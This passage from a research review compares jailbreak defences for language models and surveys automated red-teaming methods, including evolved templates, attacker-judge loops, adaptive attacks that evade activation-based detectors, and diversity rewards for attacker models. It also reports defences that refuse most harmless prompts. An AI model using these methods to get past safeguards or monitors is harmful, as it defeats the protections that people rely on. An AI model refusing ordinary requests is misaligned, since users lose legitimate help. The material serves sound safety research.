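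Some rival defences did better on those templates, but mostly by refusing most prompts, including harmless ones. SmoothLLM, which compares the model's replies across several slightly altered copies of a prompt, cut the templates' success rate to 1.5% but led to refusals on 95% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions. Llama Guard 3 cut it to 7.4% and refused 83.4% of the instructions, while DoubtProbe refused 2.2%. A near-zero attack success rate is therefore evidence that a defence recognises harm only if the study also reports how the defence treats harmless prompts.

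The comparison by Dang and colleagues shows how a defence can work perfectly on one family and fail completely on another. The table gives the share of attacks stopped on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | AIM | AutoDAN | GCG | Cipher | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 22% |
| CAST | 100% | 100% | 66% | 0% | 46% |
| InferAligner | 85% | 90% | 92% | 0% | 82% |
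| TERM | 89% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

CAST and InferAligner push the model's activations towards safe behaviour when a prompt meets a preset condition. CAST stopped all the template prompts (AIM and AutoDAN) but hardly improved the model's resistance to GCG suffixes, and neither method stopped any encoded requests. A test that used only templates would have missed CAST's failures.

TERM, Dang and colleagues' own method, measures how widely the model spreads its attention while replying and compares this with the spread while reading the prompt. When the difference persists, TERM weakens or reverses part of the model's computation. It uses no stored direction or list of attacks. It did well against all five attacks, though AIM succeeded more often against TERM than against CAST.

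A defence can also make some attacks succeed that would otherwise fail, which averages like these don't show. When Dang and colleagues compared results prompt by prompt on Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 103 of 650 attacks (15.85%) that had succeeded without it, but 56 others (8.62%) succeeded only with TERM on. TERM also made the model refuse 33 of 550 harmless prompts that it had answered without TERM, and answer nine that it had refused.

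### Static and adaptive tests

A test that uses stored prompts is static, because the attacker has finished before the defence is tried. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to beat it. The same method can appear in either kind of test. The random-search prompts that worked well on Qwen2.5-72B came from an adaptive method, but the test of DoubtProbe reused stored copies without adapting them to the defence. Their 0% success rate applies only to those 100 prompts and doesn't show that a new search would fail.

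Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compared the two kinds of test for detectors that read a model's activations or gradients. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. To count as a success, an attack must both jailbreak the model and escape detection:

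evasion success rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

Multiplying the two rates is exact only if escaping detection and jailbreaking the model are independent. This hardly matters for HiddenDetect, a detector that compares activations with a fixed refusal direction. On Llama 2, the adaptive attack succeeded 81% of the time and had an evasion success rate of 78%, so the detector caught only about 4% of attacks. On Vicuna, both rates were 90%. An attacker who knows the refusal direction can use a search to avoid it.

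Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, learns only from harmless prompts, so it has no jailbreaks to memorise. At each layer, it records which stored harmless prompts are closest to the new prompt, and it flags the new prompt if the pattern across layers is unusual. In static tests on Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

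Under adaptive attack on Vicuna, MTK still caught 85%. That is far better than HiddenDetect, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of escaping, at least one of ten would escape about 80% of the time, though an attempt that escaped would also have to jailbreak the model. MTK's own designers made the attack, and they have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for a better one. The method of suppressing attention hijacking has had even less testing, since its designers tried it only on suffixes made without the defence in place.

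Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who had not worked on R2D2, adapted their combination of a template and a suffix to that model and got harmful answers to all 50 requests they tried. Mazeika and colleagues had measured a success rate of about 6% for GCG. Both figures can be right, because GCG is one search method and the other attack was tailored to the model. But the tailored attack also used a suffix, so training against GCG had not made the model resistant to suffixes in general.

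Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) when they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences included prompting methods, further training and separate filters, so the problem was not limited to one design.

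These attackers were experts with time, computing power and knowledge of the defence, so their results do not predict how often ordinary users would get through. A defence that stops known prompts is still useful because it can prevent people from reusing templates copied from a website and force attackers to find or make something new. It may not stop those new attacks, so a developer who has tested a model only on a fixed set of known attacks cannot claim that it resists suffixes or templates as a class.

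## Attacks that are generated or searched for

Developers can train a model against any fixed collection of jailbreaks, so researchers also wanted ways to produce new ones automatically. This work is part of automated red teaming, which uses programs or models to look for a model's failures before other people find them. The earliest papers mostly give reasons for it other than the sameness of templates and suffixes.

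### What the new methods were meant to fix

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *AutoDAN* that GCG's unreadable suffixes are easy for a perplexity filter to catch, and that hand-written templates take human labour and adapt slowly when a developer updates the model. The paper mentions diversity only as an aid to the search, because varied starting prompts make the search less likely to get stuck. GPTFuzzer, from about the same time, was also meant to replace writing templates by hand. PAIR and TAP were a response to the many queries and the model access that earlier attacks required. Both produce readable prompts with few queries and without gradients.

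In 2024, the lack of variety in earlier attacks became a common reason to develop new methods. Rainbow Teaming and curiosity-driven red teaming, both from that year, treat finding many different failures as a goal in itself. Beutel and colleagues wrote that earlier methods usually produced either effective attacks or diverse ones, but seldom both. The complaint was familiar by 2026, when Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Jailbreak-Zero*, faulted most earlier methods for pursuing only a high success rate, with prompts that lack diversity and don't resemble what real users write.

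### Templates that evolve

AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones and makes random changes. It works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites a hand-written DAN prompt many times to create the first population.
2. The program scores each version by how probable it makes the affirmative opening, the same quantity that GCG optimises.
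3. It finds words that occur in high-scoring versions and puts them in place of near-synonyms in the others.
4. It keeps the best versions unchanged and draws "parents" for the remaining places at random, favouring high scores.
5. It exchanges sentences between parents, and a language model rewrites some of the results.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until the target's reply contains no refusal phrase or the search reaches its limit. In step 4, a version's weight is exp(score), which equals the opening's probability because the score is the logarithm of that probability. A version that gives the opening a 2% chance is therefore twice as likely to become a parent as one that gives it a 1% chance. The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

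Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on AdvBench requests. They made the prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tried the same prompts on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. These are the success rates by phrase search:

| Attack | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| GCG | 45.4% | 16.5% |
| Genetic search from an ordinary prompt | 27.3% | 30.2% |
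| Genetic search from the DAN prompt | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| The same, with a model doing the rewriting | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| The same, with the search over words | 60.8% | 65.8% |

Starting from a human idea helped considerably, even though the original prompt almost never worked. That prompt was unusually weak; Shen and colleagues' main templates averaged 68.5% success on the same version of GPT-3.5, though with different requests and a different way of judging. The table is therefore good evidence that the search can repair a failed template, but not that evolved templates beat the best human ones.

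As intended, AutoDAN's prompts were more readable than GCG's. On Vicuna, they had an average perplexity of 46, compared with 1,532 for GCG's. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama 2, but did not change AutoDAN's.

The result of the search is still largely a template. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used the prompt they had evolved for one request with the next 20, it worked 81% of the time on Vicuna and 28% on Llama 2. This fits the finding in *WildTeaming at Scale* that AutoDAN's prompts are nearly identical whatever the request.

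GPTFuzzer takes its name from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. It starts with a pool of human-written templates. At each step it picks one, balancing templates that have done well against those it has seldom tried. A language model then changes the template, for example by shortening, extending or rephrasing it, or by merging it with another. GPTFuzzer inserts requests into the new template, sends the results to the target, and adds the template to the pool if it succeeds. The method needs only the target's replies, and the GPTFuzzer paper reports success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2. Every new template descends from the human-written ones, so the variety of the results depends partly on the variety of those originals.

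### Prompts revised from the target's replies

PAIR starts without a template. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt for a given request, and the target model replies. A judge model scores the reply, and the attacker uses the prompt, reply and score to write a revised version. PAIR runs several of these conversations in parallel, each for a few rounds, and often finds a working prompt within 20 queries.

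TAP turns the line of revisions into a tree. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt, and an evaluator discards those that have drifted from the request. The program sends the rest to the target, scores the replies and keeps only the best prompts for the next round. Ten prompts with four revisions each would give 40 candidates. If the evaluator discarded ten, the target would receive 30, and the best ten would go on to the next round. TAP's designers reported success on more than 80% of requests with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

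Both methods generate a new prompt for each request, but each search rewards only progress towards an answer, so an attacker that has found one successful approach is not rewarded for finding another.

Jailbreak-Zero replaces revision with a large number of independent attempts. An attacker model (usually Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) receives only the request and a simple instruction, with no list of human strategies, and writes 1,000 prompts. Hu and colleagues try these on two small open models that stand in for the real target, sampling five replies from each, and a classifier counts how many of the ten are harmful. The 30 prompts with the highest counts then go to the real target. Hu and colleagues compare the success rates on 200 HarmBench requests:

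| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% | 44% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| PAIR | 34% | 66% | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| Jailbreak-Zero | 78% | 100% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

Jailbreak-Zero's figures count a request as broken if any of the 30 prompts works, so they are a poor measure of how often a single prompt succeeds. The target models date from 2024 or earlier, and different judges scored the open and closed ones. Even so, the results suggest that a capable attacker model can find jailbreaks without human templates if it makes enough attempts and a program selects the best.

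### Searching for many different attacks

Rainbow Teaming searches for a varied set of attacks. It uses a grid with, say, ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other, and each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, the program takes a prompt from the grid and has a language model adapt it to the kind of harm and style of attack in one of the cells. It then tests the new prompt on the target. A judge compares the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produces, and the better prompt stays in the cell.

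A role-play prompt that works 95% of the time can't displace a weaker prompt in another style, because the two are stored in different cells. The search therefore keeps approaches that an ordinary search would drop. The attacks vary only along the dimensions that people chose for the grid, and a cell may hold a poor attack if nothing in that style works. Rainbow Teaming reported success rates above 90% on every model it tested.

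Curiosity-driven red teaming trains the attacker model with reinforcement learning instead. The model is rewarded for prompts that produce harmful replies and for novelty, which is higher the less a prompt resembles earlier ones in wording and meaning. Repeating a successful prompt therefore earns a smaller reward each time. In experiments, this method produced a wider range of prompts without making them less effective.

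The attacker in this method also chooses what to ask about. Song and colleagues point out that the novelty score therefore doesn't separate changes of topic from changes of tactic.

Beutel and colleagues used one language model to generate a varied list of goals and trained a second to write attacks that achieve whichever goal it is given. The second model's reward depends on whether an attack achieves the goal and how much the attack differs from the model's previous attempts, which it receives as input. They reported that the attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods and had a high success rate. Their diversity score excludes the goal from the comparison, but it does not identify which tactic an attack uses.

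### Why rewarding success reduces variety

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn more reward than others. Suppose an attacker knows only two attacks, A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and B, which succeeds 80% of the time. If it uses A with probability p, its average reward is

0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p

This is highest when p = 1. B is nearly as good and would reveal a different weakness, but the best policy under a reward based only on success never uses B.

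A common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its choices. If t sets the size of the bonus, the best policy gives each attack a weight proportional to exp(reward / t):

| t | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Variety therefore depends on how large the bonus is compared with the differences in reward. With a small bonus, an advantage of ten percentage points almost eliminates B. A large bonus preserves B, but would also preserve attacks that rarely work.

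The way training proceeds adds to the effect. Most of the 2026 studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request and the program compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of 16 attacks succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successes more likely, including whatever they have in common. If three of the four present the request as fiction, the next group will probably contain more fiction, and so more fictional attacks that succeed. A tactic the model never tries gets no reward. Once all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not help bring back tactics that have disappeared.

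### How much variety attackers lose

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between training an attacker and a defender. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns, up from 60% before training. But the attackers settled on a narrow set of framings.

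Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies for the loss of entropy. An adaptive entropy bonus improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the entropy of individual tokens steady but left the dominant strategy unchanged. Both act mainly on the choice of the next token, and a model can vary its wording while telling the same kind of story. They conclude that restoring real diversity probably requires rewarding different strategies.

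Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity over time. He trained a Qwen2.5 attacker with 14 billion parameters against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in three runs, rewarding it only for successful attacks. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests. Tava calculated the average embedding distance between attacks for the same request and divided it by the distance for the untrained attacker. A ratio of 1 means no change. He decided beforehand to count a ratio clearly below 0.75 as a reduction if the attacks had also become more successful.

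| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original spread left after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of successes framed as hypothetical or fiction | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Every comparison is between attacks on the same request, so a change of subject can't explain the loss. Length explains some of it, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Adjusted for length, the estimates are still below 1, but their margins of error extend above the 0.75 threshold.

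In two runs, the spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value before it declined, perhaps because the attacker was still trying different approaches early on. Someone who measured it after only a few updates could have concluded that reinforcement learning increases variety.

The last row of the table shows why embedding spread alone is not enough. Runs 1 and 3 lost the same share of their spread, but Run 1 ended with nearly four fifths of its successes in one family of tactics, while Run 3's were divided fairly evenly among four. The family labels are approximate because a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, using the same embeddings, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

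Tava also decided to end the runs after seeing that the results had fallen below the threshold, which makes the margins of error look smaller than they are. No run used a fixed defender, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together makes the loss worse. Its main contribution is to repeat the finding with another defender, in all three runs.

### Rewarding variety directly

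Hu and colleagues changed the training examples instead of the reward. They gave their attacker 14 categories of unsafe content instead of specific requests, so it had to generate the requests as well. They fine-tuned it to prefer prompts that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B over prompts that had not. In one version, they first thinned out the successful prompts by repeatedly deleting one of the two most similar.

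| Attacker | Average success rate | Topics in up to 1,000 successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.1% | 196 |
| Fine-tuned on all kinds of successes | 56.2% | 182 |
| Fine-tuned on thinned-out successes | 52.5% | 346 |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the examples almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. That is a worthwhile trade-off for someone who wants to know what a model will answer. But the measure counts topics, so the table doesn't show how many ways the attacker had learned to get past a refusal.

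Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried to make attacks more diverse by varying the attacker's instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 36,000 instructions, each with a general goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. Training raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on goals from the training set, and from 21% to 29% on new ones. Despite the varied instructions, the successful attacks were slightly less diverse after training than before.

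Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a stock written by the untrained model. When Qwen3-8B was also the target, this slightly reduced success on familiar goals, but it increased success on new goals and made the successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. With Gemma 3 12B as the target and three passes through the training data instead of one, the same reward made training collapse, and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. They had given the two rewards equal weight and did not have the resources to try other combinations, so the collapse may be due to the settings. The improvement may be partly luck, because each result comes from a single run.

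The design of the reward may also matter. It favors attacks that differ from a fixed set of old ones, but doesn't require the new attacks to differ from each other, so an attacker could earn it by moving all its attacks to the same new tactic. This evidently did not happen in the run that worked.

Song and colleagues designed CoFiBreak to avoid both problems, with a reward for diversity at two levels. It writes a series of messages that lead up to a request over several turns. At the coarse level, a judge model labels the strategies in each message, and a conversation earns more for strategies that are rare in its group. For a conversation that uses a single strategy, the reward is

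−log(average share of that strategy in the group)

If role-play makes up 80% of the group and translation 20%, a conversation that relies only on role-play gets a reward of about 0.22, and one that relies only on translation gets about 1.61. At the fine level, a conversation gets a higher reward the further its embedding is from those of earlier conversations and others in the group, again with the request left out. This discourages the attacker from reusing the same character or output format within a strategy.

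A conversation receives the diversity rewards only if its attack was effective enough, so the attacker gains nothing from new attacks that fail. In a small test with 30 requests, removing that condition raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered first-attempt success from 67% to 41%. Increasing the weight of the diversity rewards also lowered success. At a little over twice the normal weight, the share of requests for which an attack succeeded within five attempts fell from 93% to 73%.

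Song and colleagues trained the attacker only against Llama 3.1 8B and then sent its messages unchanged to newer models. They compared it with SEMA, an attacker trained only for success, and with Crescendo, which has a model escalate a conversation step by step in response to the target's answers. The table gives the share of requests broken within ten attempts:

| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6, AdvBench | Claude Opus 4.6, HarmBench | GPT-5-mini, AdvBench | GPT-5-mini, HarmBench |
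|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 24.4% | 24.5% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| Crescendo | 36.0% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| CoFiBreak | 71.0% | 52.8% | 20.0% | 35.2% |

CoFiBreak did best in three of the four tests. Varying the attack helps when the attacker gets ten attempts, because a new tactic may succeed where a near-copy of a failed attempt would fail again. Variety can't be the whole explanation, since CoFiBreak's first attempts also did better than SEMA's on Claude Opus 4.6 (27.9% against 4.4% on AdvBench).

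Song and colleagues counted strategies with a list of 397 fine-grained tactics that was not used in training. They compared equal numbers of successful attacks from each attacker, so that a larger sample could not inflate the count. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many different tactics as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model assigned the labels and may have missed or confused some tactics, but it labelled both attackers' attacks by the same procedure. This is the strongest evidence so far that a reward can increase strategy diversity as well as surface diversity without making attacks less effective.

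The models also had different weaknesses. Fictional settings worked best on GPT-5-mini, while asking for instructions one step at a time worked best on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker that relied on fiction would have found GPT-5-mini's main weakness but missed that of the other two. The ten most common tactics made up only about half of all uses on each model.

### Training defences on generated attacks

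Several studies find that training a model on generated attacks makes it safer. Rainbow Teaming fine-tuned Llama 2 on prompts from its grid and reported a large improvement in safety with no loss of general ability. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model for safety in two rounds, using the attacks they had found. The success rate of an attacker that was not fine-tuned fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. An attacker that they retrained after each round still found many weaknesses. Its success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and it found about as many topics as before.

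Bullwinkel and colleagues give the most detailed results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender. They compare it with AdvGame, which also trains an attacker and a defender together, using figures that AdvGame's developers published. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates. WildJailbreak is a set of adversarial prompts, the DAN prompts come from Shen and colleagues' study, and XSTest contains harmless questions that look harmful.

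| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN prompts | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |

Training against the larger attacker cut the attack success rate by about three quarters on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but by only about two fifths on the DAN prompts. An old family of templates therefore still worked fairly well against a defender trained on newly generated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range of framings may be the reason and that more varied attacks might help, but they did not test either idea. AdvGame's defender did much better on the DAN prompts, but it also refused more of the harmless questions, so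 some of its advantage may come from greater caution.

Comparing the two attackers does not show whether variety makes the training work, either. The defender that faced the larger attacker was safer on every test, but that attacker was also stronger, and nobody measured whether it was more varied. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on equally many, equally successful attacks, one set varied and the other repetitive, and then test both on unfamiliar kinds of attack. None of these studies does that. Padmakumar and colleagues leave defensive training to future work, and Song and colleagues propose CoFiBreak's attacks as training material without training a model on them. So there is good evidence that training on generated attacks helps, but these studies offer only indirect evidence that variety is the reason.
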